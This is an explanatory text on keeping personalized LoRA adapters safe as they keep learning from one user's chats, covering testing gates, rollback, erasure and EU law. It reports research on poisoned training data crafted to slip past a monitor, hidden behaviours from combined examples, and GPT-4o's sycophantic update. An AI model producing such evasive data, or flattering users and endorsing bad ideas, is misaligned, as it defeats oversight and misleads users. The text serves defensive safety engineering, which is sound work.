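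Every update needs its own safety test because earlier results may not hold after the weights change. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that two models can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same training step. They also built language models that passed standard safety tests, then answered harmful requests after one update on harmless data. They trained those models to fail this way, so ordinary adapters may be much less fragile. But the proof still means that testing an adapter once can't guarantee it will stay safe as it keeps learning.

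### Screening the conversations

The stage that takes the least computation is a classifier that reads each new conversation and removes harmful material before training. This stops crude attacks, such as a user pasting in hundreds of dangerous questions with answers. It doesn't catch maths problems or household budgets that happen to weaken the model's refusals when it trains on them, because they contain nothing to flag.

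A skilled attacker can also get harmful training data past a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training examples meant to misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor much like Anthropic's own. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that looked harmless to the monitor but taught the model bad behaviour. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since Claude could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic uses such screening as only one of several defences.

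A screen that judges each example separately can also miss harm that examples cause only in combination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden behaviour once the researchers added similar clean examples. A provider that checks only last night's conversations can therefore miss their effect when combined with months of earlier ones. It also can't assume that a large amount of ordinary chat will dilute a few bad examples.

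*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to screen the whole training set before checking individual rows. A forecaster predicts whether the data will make a model broadly misaligned, for instance by teaching it a consistent bad character, and a classifier then flags the rows that contribute. This suits the problem better than checking rows alone, but the forecast can be wrong, so the provider still has to test the trained adapter.

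### Training that limits drift

The provider can also change the training itself. Alssum and colleagues compared several existing methods for stopping a model from forgetting old tasks. They treated refusing harmful requests as the old task.

**Mixing in safety examples.** The best version they tested, dark experience replay, keeps a small store of harmful requests with refusals, along with the logits z that the safe model produced for them. Training then minimizes

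L = L_user + λ × E[‖f(x) − z‖²]

L_user is the ordinary error on the user's data, f(x) is the current model's logits on a stored request x, and λ sets how much weight the stored requests get. The model learns from Ines's chats while the second term keeps its responses to harmful requests from changing.

**Penalizing changes to important weights.** Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much the safe behaviour depends on each weight θ_i, calls this importance F_i, and minimizes

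L = L_user + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²

Unimportant weights can move freely, while important ones incur a growing penalty as they leave their safe values.

**Projecting the update.** Averaged gradient episodic memory, or A-GEM, calculates one gradient g on the user's data and another, s, on stored safety examples. If g · s is negative, a step that helps with the user's data would make refusals worse. The program then removes the conflicting part:

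g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), then g′ is (3, 0). The user's data still moves the weights in the first direction but no longer in the second.

The table shows results for a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths problems through a rank-8 adapter. It includes the method from the previous section that keeps the model's final activations close to their old values. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

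| Method | Harmful compliance, clean data | Harmful compliance, 10% harmful data | Maths problems solved, clean data | Harmless requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| Safety examples with stored logits | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Projection during training (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% | – |
| Penalty on important weights | 44.8% | – | 23.8% | – |
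| Matching old activations | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

Replaying safety examples has the strongest evidence. It kept harmful compliance below 6 percent on all three tasks tested, even when a tenth of the data was harmful, and at 4.8 percent on maths when the harmful share rose to 30 percent. The weight penalty barely helped on maths, and it lowered the programming score from 20.7 to 8.5 percent. With activation matching, harmful compliance rose to 55.6 percent when a fifth of the data was harmful, despite the method's good results in the table. Its rates with clean and poisoned data are also identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error.

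The provider can reuse the same safety examples for every user. Alssum and colleagues used 250 with 5,000 training examples, and even 50 kept harmful compliance to 3.5 percent on the poisoned maths data. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the model can also refuse harmless requests. Ines asks about drug doses and seizures, which can resemble questions about self-harm or poisoning, so a model that refuses one in seven such requests would be much less useful to her.

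Another form of projection works on the finished adapter. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after safety training, treats the difference as a set of safe directions, and projects the adapter onto those directions where it departs too far from them. In the poisoned tests, harmful compliance was still between 24 and 72 percent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLoRA on harmless data and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safest version reduced harmful answers from 6.9 to 2.5 percent but also cut maths accuracy from 68 to 50 percent. A less strict version reduced harmful answers to 3.2 percent and lost less than a point of accuracy. On Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse.

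*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) proposes two protective adapters that the provider trains once and reuses for every user. One switches off the model's refusals while the user's adapter trains, presumably so that the user's adapter is less likely to learn unsafe behaviour. The other strengthens refusals afterwards. The design needs no safety examples during each user's training, which would be convenient for a provider with a million users.

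### Dropping risky examples

The provider can instead leave out the examples most likely to do damage. Bach and colleagues calculate the size of each example's gradient and train only on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size. The next table compares this method with others across their sequence of four harmless tasks. Each cell gives average harmful compliance, then average task score.

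| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% / 59.1 | 44.2% / 46.5 | 16.6% / 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1% / 58.9 | 31.9% / 46.8 | 11.8% / 55.0 |
| Penalty on important weights | 17.4% / 59.5 | 40.2% / 46.2 | 14.1% / 55.0 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% / 60.9 | 18.3% / 46.4 | 6.0% / 58.1 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% / 60.1 | 13.3% / 44.5 | 3.0% / 56.3 |

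Choosing examples with medium gradients made all three models safer without lowering the task score by more than a tenth of a point. Choosing those with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but the task score was 1 to 2 points lower than with medium ones. Limiting the size of each gradient hardly helped, leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 31.2 percent, so the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. The method adds 51 percent to the computation, which would raise the cost of Ines's adapter from about 10 cents to about 15.

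The task scores probably understate how much the filter harms personalization. The filter drops the examples that differ most from what the base model would have written, and a personal adapter is meant to learn those differences. If Ines likes three-word answers, the examples that show this may be the first ones it removes. Maths and reading tests can't detect this loss. A provider could measure it by checking how much of an adapter's advantage on unseen text from its owner remains after filtering.

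Wang and colleagues, who tracked how weights drift in a danger direction, score examples by where they push the model. For each example, they calculate the change ΔW it would make to each adapted matrix m in one training step. The score is

risk = Σ over m of (ΔW_m/‖ΔW_m‖) · (V_danger,m − V_safety,m)

with both V directions scaled to length 1. Dividing by the length of the change stops short answers from getting high scores merely because their gradients are large. This method might therefore keep Ines's harmless quirks while removing examples that really do weaken refusals.

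The ranking worked well on public instruction data. Training Qwen3-8B on three groups ranked between the riskiest and the safest thousand Dolly examples led to harmful compliance rates of 29, 10 and 7 percent. Removing only the riskiest thousand would therefore leave examples that can do considerable damage. Scores from the 8-billion-weight model also ranked the groups correctly for models with 14 and 32 billion weights, so a provider can do the scoring on a smaller model. But the examples didn't come from one person's chats, and the experiment doesn't show how well an adapter trained on the safest ones would suit its user.

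Minimizing the rate of harmful answers is the wrong goal for Ines's adapter, because a model that refuses everything achieves it. A sensible starting point is to replay a small set of safety examples for every user, add harmless requests that look suspicious so that the model keeps answering them, and drop only the examples with the highest risk scores.

### Testing the result

Even carefully trained updates need testing, because the amount of drift is hard to predict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same set of maths problems as Alssum and colleagues, but ordinary LoRA training raised the share of harmful answers only from 5.1 to 6.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.8 to 7.0 percent on Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that they started from the developers' finished chat models, whereas Alssum and colleagues did their own, much smaller safety training. Yet Bach and colleagues also started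 from finished chat models and saw large losses.

Suppose the provider sends each new version 200 harmful requests and raises an alarm if it answers 7 or more. A healthy copy answers 1 percent of such requests and a degraded one 5 percent. If the results are independent, the chance that a copy with rate p answers exactly k of n requests is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. A healthy copy answers 2 on average, but chance alone takes it to 7 or more in 0.43 percent of tests. That sounds negligible, but it means about 4,300 false alarms in every round of a million copies. A degraded copy answers 10 on average and still stays at 6 or below in 12.4 percent of tests, so the gate misses about one in eight.

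Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. An alarm at 5 answers would miss 2.6 percent of degraded copies but would wrongly flag about 52,000 healthy ones. To catch more degraded copies without most of these false alarms, the provider can use the lower threshold to choose which copies get a second test. It sends each of those copies 1,000 new requests and rejects any copy that answers 25 or more.

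| | One test: alarm at 7 of 200 | Two tests: 5 of 200, then 25 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy copies rejected, per million | about 4,300 | about 2 |
| Degraded copies missed | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| Average requests per healthy copy | 200 | 252 |

The improvement is greatest when degraded copies are rare. If one copy in 1,000 is degraded, the single test produces about 880 correct alarms and 4,300 false ones, so five out of six alarms are false. The two-stage test produces about 970 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and uses about a quarter more requests. It is less good at catching mild damage. A copy that answers 3 percent of harmful requests would pass nearly 40 percent of the time.

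These figures also hold only if damage is spread evenly across subjects. SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, has 44 categories, so a test of 200 requests has room for only four or five from each. If an adapter answers all five requests about fraud but is otherwise undamaged, the single test would miss the problem 42 percent of the time. The provider should therefore check the results by category as well as the total.

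The calculation also leaves out errors by the judge, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compared an automated image judge with human judgments and found that the judge wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe images and missed 11 percent of harmful ones. A text judge with the same error rates would flag about 22 of a healthy copy's 200 answers and 28 of a degraded copy's. An alarm set at 7 flagged answers would go off for almost every user, and no other threshold would separate healthy copies from degraded ones well. The provider has to measure its judge's errors and set the threshold from the results on adapters known to be healthy.

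Judges can be especially unreliable on fine-tuned models. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions, it answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The researchers recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety. They also found that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A provider should keep its tests and judge fixed between updates, and use a second set of tests to check that adapters don't pass only the first.

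### What to include in the test

The provider should test each update on the same harmful requests with and without a sentence urging the model to comply. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) found that training models on sycophantic replies substantially weakened their refusals when requests included such a sentence. Testing only direct requests could miss this change, which may also occur in an adapter trained to please its owner. The tests should also include messages such as Ines's plan to stop her medication, where the danger is agreement rather than a forbidden answer.

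*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also argues for separate scores, because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. Its benchmark covers eight behaviours and compares each fine-tuned model with the base model and with harmless controls. Small adapters need these wider tests too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training a 32-billion-weight model on covertly insecure code made it broadly misaligned when done through low-rank adapters, but hardly at all when done through full fine-tuning. The experiment covered only one model.

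More tests also mean more false alarms. Eight independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 0.43 percent, would together flag about 34,000 of every million healthy copies, so a second stage is even more useful when the provider tests for several behaviours.

The provider has to test Ines's copy with the shared component and the team adapter loaded, because drift in the three can add up. It therefore has to retest all million copies whenever it updates the shared component. If each request and answer total 150 tokens and the judge is as large as the assistant, testing one copy on 200 requests takes about 2.4 seconds on one high-end chip, and testing a million copies costs around $2,000. Training on one night of Ines's chats takes only about half a second. Updating weekly instead of nightly would cut the cost of testing by six sevenths and give healthy copies fewer chances to fail by accident.

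### Releasing, holding or rejecting

The provider puts a new version into service if it passes the first test. Otherwise, Ines keeps using the previous version while the second test runs. If the new version fails again, the provider rejects it and can retrain with more safety examples or without the latest conversations. The update record should include the rejected version and its scores.

Retraining until a copy passes would defeat the purpose of testing. A degraded copy has a 12.4 percent chance of passing the single test, but if the provider trains five equally degraded copies and tests each on new requests, the chance that at least one passes is 48 percent. With the two-stage test, the chance for five copies is about 12 percent. The provider should limit the number of attempts and require any later attempt to pass a longer test.

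The test should also compare each version with a fixed standard, such as the base model's results, not just the previous version. Otherwise an adapter could get slightly worse every week without ever failing the test, much as weights in the earlier experiments drifted a long way before safety collapsed.

A new user has no previous adapter to fall back on. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends cautious defaults when there is little evidence about a user's preferences, and the option of an assistant without personalization. For Ines's first update, the fallback would be the base model with her text notes. Undoing an update that turns out to be unsafe after she has used it is a different task for the provider.

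### Safeguards outside the user's weights

Some degraded copies will pass the tests, so the provider also needs safeguards that training on Ines's chats can't change. These are usually separate classifiers, one that checks each request before it reaches the assistant and another that checks the answer before the user sees it. Their weights are frozen and the same for everyone, so the provider can test them once and use them with a million adapters.

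Output classifiers can stop many of the harmful answers a degraded adapter gives. If the adapter answers 5 percent of harmful requests and the classifier stops 90 percent of those answers, users get answers to only 0.5 percent of harmful requests. This assumes that the 90 percent rate holds for the answers the adapter lets through, which may be less obviously harmful. The classifier can also block harmless requests. If a million users each send 20 requests a day and it wrongly blocks one in 1,000, that is 20,000 a day. People like Ines, who regularly ask about medication, would probably have more than their share blocked.

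Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind now start with activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and use a larger classifier only when needed. Probes use orders of magnitude less compute, but Ines's adapter changes the activations they read, so a probe that works on the base model may work less well on her copy. The provider can avoid this by running the request through the base model without any adapters and applying the probe there, but this means processing the request twice.

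Classifiers mainly catch content that is dangerous on its face. If Ines says she wants to stop her medication and the assistant congratulates her, the reply may contain nothing a classifier would block. The same is true if the assistant stops mentioning certain jobs or holidays because of her epilepsy. A general classifier misses these failures because they come from the information the assistant has about its user, and the replies themselves look ordinary and friendly.

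For such cases, the provider can use the input classifier to detect requests about health, money or a legal dispute, then unload the adapter and answer with the base model. This works only if the adapter hasn't been merged into the base model's weights, and it removes personalization where Ines may value it most. Her text notes could still supply the diagnosis, but information about a user in the prompt can also make a model more agreeable, so the provider has to test that version too.

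## Rolling one user's copy back to a safe state

Some weakened adapters will pass the tests and reach their owners. Suppose the provider adds new harmful requests to its tests and finds that the adapter Ines has used for weeks answers 15 percent of them. The provider now needs to roll the adapter back, which means replacing it with an earlier or repaired version. The bluntest method is to switch the adapter off, and the most precise is to correct only the part of the weights that causes the harmful answers.

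### Switching the adapter off or turning it down

Unloading Ines's adapter takes effect with her next message. She loses everything the adapter learned, though the assistant can still read her text notes. If the provider never merged her adapter into the base model and the fault is in her adapter, it needs no experiment to show that safe behaviour returns, because it has already tested the remaining weights. If the drift came from the team adapter or the component shared by all users, unloading hers would change little, so the provider has to test the remaining combination too.

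A provider could instead keep the adapter running behind a filter made for it. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a network that measures how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations on a few prompts, then generates a small classifier for that model. The classifier refuses harmful requests and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest. This cut the rate of harmful responses from 19–31 percent to below 1 percent, while task accuracy stayed within 1 percent on average. The weights are still unsafe, so the filter is only a temporary measure.

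The provider can also turn the adapter down by multiplying it by a number α between 0 and 1:

W = W0 + αBA

At α = 1 the adapter has its full effect, and α = 0 is the same as unloading it. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) blended fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which for an adapter amounts to choosing α. This often reduced harmful compliance to near its level before fine-tuning, while the model kept its new skills. The "danger direction" from the earlier experiments may explain this. If an adapter has moved the weights 6 units in that direction, halving α reduces the shift to 3, which may be small enough for refusals to work.

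*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) gives a rule for choosing the scale, α. The rule is to test α at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then choose the largest value that stays within an error limit, provided every smaller value tested does too. If no value qualifies, α is set to 0. Of 24 fine-tuned models, 17 kept α at 1, six were reduced to 0.75 and one to 0.5. The rule was designed to limit the loss of correct answers, not refusals, and it didn't meet the study's strictest risk criterion. A provider could apply it to refusals by sending 200 harmful requests at each of the four scales, which would take about ten seconds. The drawback for Ines is that lowering α weakens everything her copy has learned equally, including the email style she likes.

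### Restoring an earlier version

Loading last month's 8.4-megabyte file also takes seconds, and Ines loses only what the adapter has learned since. But an earlier version isn't necessarily safer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters on three harmless tasks in six different orders and measured harmful compliance after each task. These are three of the results for Llama-3-8B:

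| Order of tasks | Before training | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, science questions, code | 5.8% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Code, summaries, science questions | 5.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science questions, summaries, code | 5.8% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

In the first row, rolling back from the last version to the one before it would have raised harmful compliance from 24.6 to 38.8 percent. Only the model from before any training was close to safe. Each of these steps used 5,000 examples, as many as Ines's entire history, so her nightly versions would differ much less. Still, the provider has to choose a version by its test results rather than its age.

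Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, similarly saved a checkpoint after every stage of personalization and tested it on new tasks, old tasks and a fixed reference set. A provider with such records can quickly find a candidate checkpoint to restore. The provider should then run the current tests on that checkpoint, because the earlier tests missed the fault.

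### Retraining from filtered data

If no earlier version is both safe and recent, the provider can train a new adapter from the base model, leaving out the conversations with the highest risk scores and mixing in safety examples. By the earlier estimate, this takes two minutes and costs ten cents, and Ines loses only what the adapter learned from the omitted conversations. Real training runs can take longer. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 17 minutes and 2.6 hours per adapter for one kind of safety training, with larger models taking longer.

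The evidence for retraining is strong. Arazzi and colleagues trained adapters for professional subjects on seven base models. Across those models, the adapters answered 69.8 percent of harmful requests when trained on subject data alone, and 1.4 percent when the data included safety examples. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the adapters had to supply all the safe behaviour. Ines's base model already refuses harmful requests, which should make the adapter's task easier.

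The result of a rollback depends on how the provider uses the safety examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared training on written refusals with matching the original model's logits. The original Mistral-7B complied with 52.1 percent of harmful requests and refused 13.0 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious. After training on written refusals, these rates were 1.0 and 66.4 percent. After matching the logits, they were 46.7 and 18.1 percent, close to the original. Llama's harmful compliance rate was 5.8 percent originally and 4.9 percent after matching the logits. Matching logits therefore returns a model to roughly its original behaviour, which suits a rollback if the base model was safe.

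### Repairing the finished weights

Repair is useful when Ines's old conversations no longer exist or when the provider wants to keep everything the adapter has learned. The simplest repair is a little more training on safety examples. Guo and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 harmless examples and brought their compliance with harmful requests back to 0 percent with ten safety examples. For models trained on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. General test scores for the repaired Llama adapters fell by less than a tenth of a point or rose slightly.

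In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used only one example to repair models that had been trained to comply with harmful requests. The example was a refused request to bypass security checks, which an algorithm had picked as especially effective. Training Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful compliance to 95.5 percent, and training it on the single example then reduced this to 0. Mistral's rate fell from 98.5 to 16.4 percent, slightly below its level before the harmful training. The repair took one or two minutes of GPU time on a model with 7 billion weights. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where the fine-tuning service required at least ten examples.

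This quick repair may not last, because one more update to Ines's adapter could undo it. In the earlier tests by Guo and colleagues, models with a perfect refusal record lost it again after training on 100 harmless examples. The provider would therefore have to keep replaying safety examples after the repair. It also has to check separately for needless refusals, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed even when a model refused far more harmless requests.

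Projection repairs an adapter without any training. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, describe a gentler version of SafeLoRA. Instead of projecting a whole update onto the safe directions, it splits the update into four blocks according to how far each agrees with those directions on the input and output sides. It leaves the block that agrees on both sides alone and multiplies each of the others by

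γ = 1/(1 + E/E_ref)

E is the block's energy, which is the sum of its squared weight changes. E_ref is the energy of the agreeing block plus 5 percent of the total energy. If the agreeing block holds 20 percent of the energy and one other block holds 80 percent, E_ref is 25 percent of the total, and the method shrinks the other block to 24 percent of its size. If the shares were reversed, the other block would keep 81 percent of its size.

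CSULoRA reduced the rate of harmful compliance from 60.6 to 1.7 percent in a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had trained on data with 5 percent harmful examples. The model kept about 60 percent of its improvement in following instructions. SafeLoRA didn't help that model at all, but it reduced the rate from 48.9 to 4.0 percent in a Gemma model.

Arazzi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tried CSULoRA on adapters for eight professional subjects. Harmful compliance fell only from 54.1 to 43.6 percent. When they compared unsafe adapters with versions trained safely on the same subject, the changes needed pointed in almost completely different directions from one subject to another. That would explain why a single set of safe directions can't repair every adapter. They have a competing method to promote, but CSULoRA's own test used only one kind of training data and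 judged refusals by matching set phrases, so its result is probably too optimistic for Ines.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that SafeLoRA reduced Llama's average compliance with harmful requests from 38.3 to 20.3 percent, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. The original Llama refused 72.4 percent of those harmless requests, so SafeLoRA had partly restored the original model's caution, including its excessive refusals. SafeLoRA made no improvement on Mistral at its usual setting.

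The competing method from Arazzi and colleagues is a neural network that turns an unsafe adapter into a safer one in a single pass. It cut average harmful compliance from about 70 to 13 percent and kept about 88 percent of the adapter's knowledge. The provider would have to train this network once for each base model, on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters. Arazzi and colleagues got harmful compliance of only 1.4 percent by training with safety examples, so a provider that still has Ines's conversations should retrain.

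Scaling an adapter down is a merge, since it blends the adapted model with the original. Another merge, RESTA, adds a "safety vector", the weight difference between a safe model and a deliberately harmful one. In the tests by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, RESTA reduced harmful compliance on the Llama model to 5.2 percent, far below SafeLoRA's result, but the model then followed instructions less well than before any fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) likewise reports that RESTA gives up either task performance or safety. Alssum and colleagues describe a third merge, MagMax, which keeps the larger of two changes for each weight, the one from safety training or the one from the user's data, so the user's data can override safety training wherever its change is larger.

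| Method | Time for one user | What Ines loses | Does safe behaviour return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | Next message | All trained personalization | Yes, if the fault is in her file |
| Scale down | About ten seconds of tests | Some of everything | Often |
| Restore a checkpoint | Seconds, plus tests | What it learned since | Only if that version was safe |
| Retrain from filtered data | Minutes to hours | What the omitted chats taught | Usually, with safety examples |
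| Brief safety training | A minute or two | Very little, if it doesn't over-refuse | Yes, but perhaps not for long |
| Project or merge | One pass over the weights | Varies | Varies widely |

A sensible order is to unload the adapter at once, then look for a recent version that passes the current tests, and retrain if there isn't one.

### When a rollback meets an erasure

Restoring an old version can bring back something Ines has asked the provider to forget. Suppose the provider updates her adapter weekly, and she first mentions her divorce in the chats used to train version 5. In week 9 she asks the provider to forget the subject, and it rebuilds the adapter from the base model without those chats. In week 11 the provider finds that the adapter has drifted.

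| Version | How the provider made it | Trained on the divorce? | Can the provider restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Weekly updates | No | Yes, if it passes current tests |
| 5 to 8 | Weekly updates on top of version 4 | Yes | No, and the files should be gone |
| 9 | Rebuilt from the base model | No | Yes, if it passes current tests |
| 10 | Version 9 plus one week of chats | No | Yes, if it passes current tests |
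| 11 | Version 10 plus one week of chats | No | No, because it has drifted |

Version 8 still contains the divorce, so the provider should have deleted it in week 9 as part of answering the request, even though it has two months of learning and may have an excellent safety record. If the file has survived in a backup, restoring it would undo the erasure. Version 7 has the same problem, even if Ines didn't mention the divorce that week, because it was built from version 5.

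The rule follows from what each version inherits. Let N(v) be the conversations the provider added in version v, and D(v) all those that could have influenced it. Then

D(v) = D(parent of v) ∪ N(v)

The base model counts as having no conversations from Ines. The provider may keep version v only if D(v) shares no conversations with E, the set of conversations she has had erased. Scaling or repairing a version doesn't change D(v), so a repaired copy of version 8 would be just as unusable as the original.

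The provider can extend its deletion log to list erased conversations and deleted adapters. After each erasure, a program finds and deletes every version whose D(v) includes one of the erased conversations. The program that loads adapters should also check each file against the log, so that nobody can restore version 8 by mistake.

In week 11, the provider therefore tests version 10, then version 9. If both fail, it could return to version 4, but Ines's copy would lose seven weeks of learning. It would be better to start again from the base model and replay her remaining conversations with more safety examples. The provider must check the ledger for this replay too, and leave out anything covered by a withdrawal of consent. Resolving the conflict between safety and erasure this way costs about ten cents for one user, as long as her conversations still exist.

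The conflict between rollback and deletion is harder to resolve for the component that serves everyone. If the provider retrains this component every two months and gets 300 deletion requests a month, each retraining removes the data of about 600 people. Restoring a version from before the last retraining would bring all of that data back. The provider can return to an earlier version from the current cycle without undoing any deletions, because requests received since the last retraining haven't yet taken effect in any version. If no version from the current cycle is safe, the provider has to switch the component off until it has trained a new one.

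### How long to keep old versions

The GDPR lets a provider keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A provider keeps old adapters so that it can roll back, so the retention period should depend on how long a fault can go unnoticed. In the earlier calculation, a mildly degraded copy passed the two-stage test almost 40 percent of the time. Its chance of passing seven nights in a row would be 0.4⁷, or about 0.2 percent, if the results were independent. Because the nightly tests resemble one another, the actual chance is higher, so one week of versions is a minimum. Faults that no test covers, such as growing agreement with the user, can take months to notice.

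A provider could reasonably keep seven daily versions of each adapter, four weekly ones and three monthly ones. These 14 files take up 118 megabytes per user, or 118 terabytes for a million users. Keeping every nightly version for a year would take about 3 petabytes for the same million users and leave 365 copies of each person's habits for someone to steal. An erasure overrides any schedule. An adapter shouldn't outlast the conversations that trained it unless Ines has chosen this, because the provider needs those conversations to remove a single subject.

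A provider can keep the update records, with their digests and test scores, longer than the adapters, because the records reveal far less. Keeping the adapters that long, as evidence in case someone later claims that one caused harm, would mean storing millions of intimate files for a few possible lawsuits. When someone reports a specific harm, the provider can seal a copy of the adapter involved for that case.

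### When the base model changes

The provider will eventually replace the base model, and none of the old adapters will fit the new one. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-1.7B and its successor. The successor has 24 layers instead of 28, three quarters of its attention layers work differently, and its vocabulary is 248,000 tokens, up from about 152,000. An adapter trained for the old model has nowhere to attach in much of the new one.

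Researchers measured how upgrading the base model affected 19 people's adapters, which predicted how each person would tag films. Starting again with a general adapter reduced accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points on the two Qwen upgrades. The old adapter could be copied to the new model only when that model had the same structure with different weights. Even then, accuracy fell by 7 points, and the new model got 23 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. Retraining on each person's history brought accuracy slightly above its old level, but required keeping that history, including every choice the person had made.

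An alternative is to use the old adapted model as a teacher. The old model answers a set of stored prompts, and a new adapter learns to give the same answers on the new base model. With a person's past film descriptions but none of their tags, accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of full retraining. For a model with 4 billion weights, this took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20 percent of the battery. A provider could therefore delete more of the user's history without losing the personalization.

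The method may pass unsafe behavior from the old adapter to the new one, though Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusals. If Ines's old adapter has learned to congratulate her on stopping her medication, the new one may learn to do the same. The old adapter can also pass on erased facts if the provider picks a version that still contains them. The provider should therefore use only a version that passes both the current safety tests and the check against the ledger. If the provider still has her conversations, it can retrain on them instead and avoid copying the old adapter's mistakes.

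A new base model also makes the old checkpoints useless for rollback, unless the provider keeps the old base model running. It could do so for a month or two in case the upgrade goes badly. After that, the old adapters have no purpose, and the provider should delete them.

### What users lose in a sudden change

In February 2023, Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, blocked erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or become a stranger, and moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

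*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and think less of the new version, and experiments supported this explanation. Ines uses her assistant for emails and budgets, so she would probably react less strongly. But a per-user adapter is meant to make the assistant feel familiar, and some owners will confide in it for years.

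On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It first changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. OpenAI later said that its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. It had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It also admitted that it should have announced the update.

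Users had spent only a few days with the flattering version of OpenAI's model, whereas some Replika users had known their companion for years. An early rollback takes less away from users, which is another reason to test often. OpenAI could also correct the model for everyone at once because they all shared it. A provider of adapters may find a fault in one person's copy that no other user has noticed or can confirm.

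### Notice, appeal and refusal

The provider should tell Ines about a rollback when it happens, or beforehand if the fault isn't urgent. A useful notice would include the behaviour that changed, the version she now has, what the assistant may have forgotten, and when a repaired adapter will be ready. The provider should also explain that ordinary conversations can cause drift, so that a message saying her copy "answered dangerous requests" doesn't sound like an accusation. It can leave out the exact test questions, because they would help someone train an adapter to pass the test.

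She also needs a way to challenge the decision, because some alarms will be false. Even the two-stage test rejects about two healthy copies in a million, or roughly 700 a year if the provider tests a million copies every night. If she appeals, a staff member could order a longer test with new requests, without reading her conversations. The GDPR guarantees human review only for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an email style is very unlikely to qualify, but a person who relies on an adapted assistant to communicate might have a good case.

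Ines shouldn't be able to insist on keeping an adapter that helps with fraud or weapons, because other people would bear the harm. She has a stronger claim to keep an adapter whose only fault is agreeing with her too much. Even then, a provider doesn't have to run a service it considers dangerous to her, and the liability rules below prevent it from relying on a waiver. She should still be able to choose between the available safe versions or have the adapter deleted instead of repaired. If the adapter is on her phone, the provider may have no practical way to force a rollback.

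### Rules for products that keep learning

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive already applies to most paid assistants. It also covers free ones if the user provides personal data that the company uses for more than running the service, such as training a component that all users share. If a change isn't needed to keep the service in line with the contract, the company may make it only when the contract gives a valid reason, the change costs the user nothing, and the company explains it clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must give reasonable advance notice. The user can then cancel within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version.

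A rollback that only repairs a safety fault probably falls outside those conditions, because it restores the service the user was entitled to expect. If the provider uses the fault as a reason to remove personal adapters altogether, Ines could cancel.

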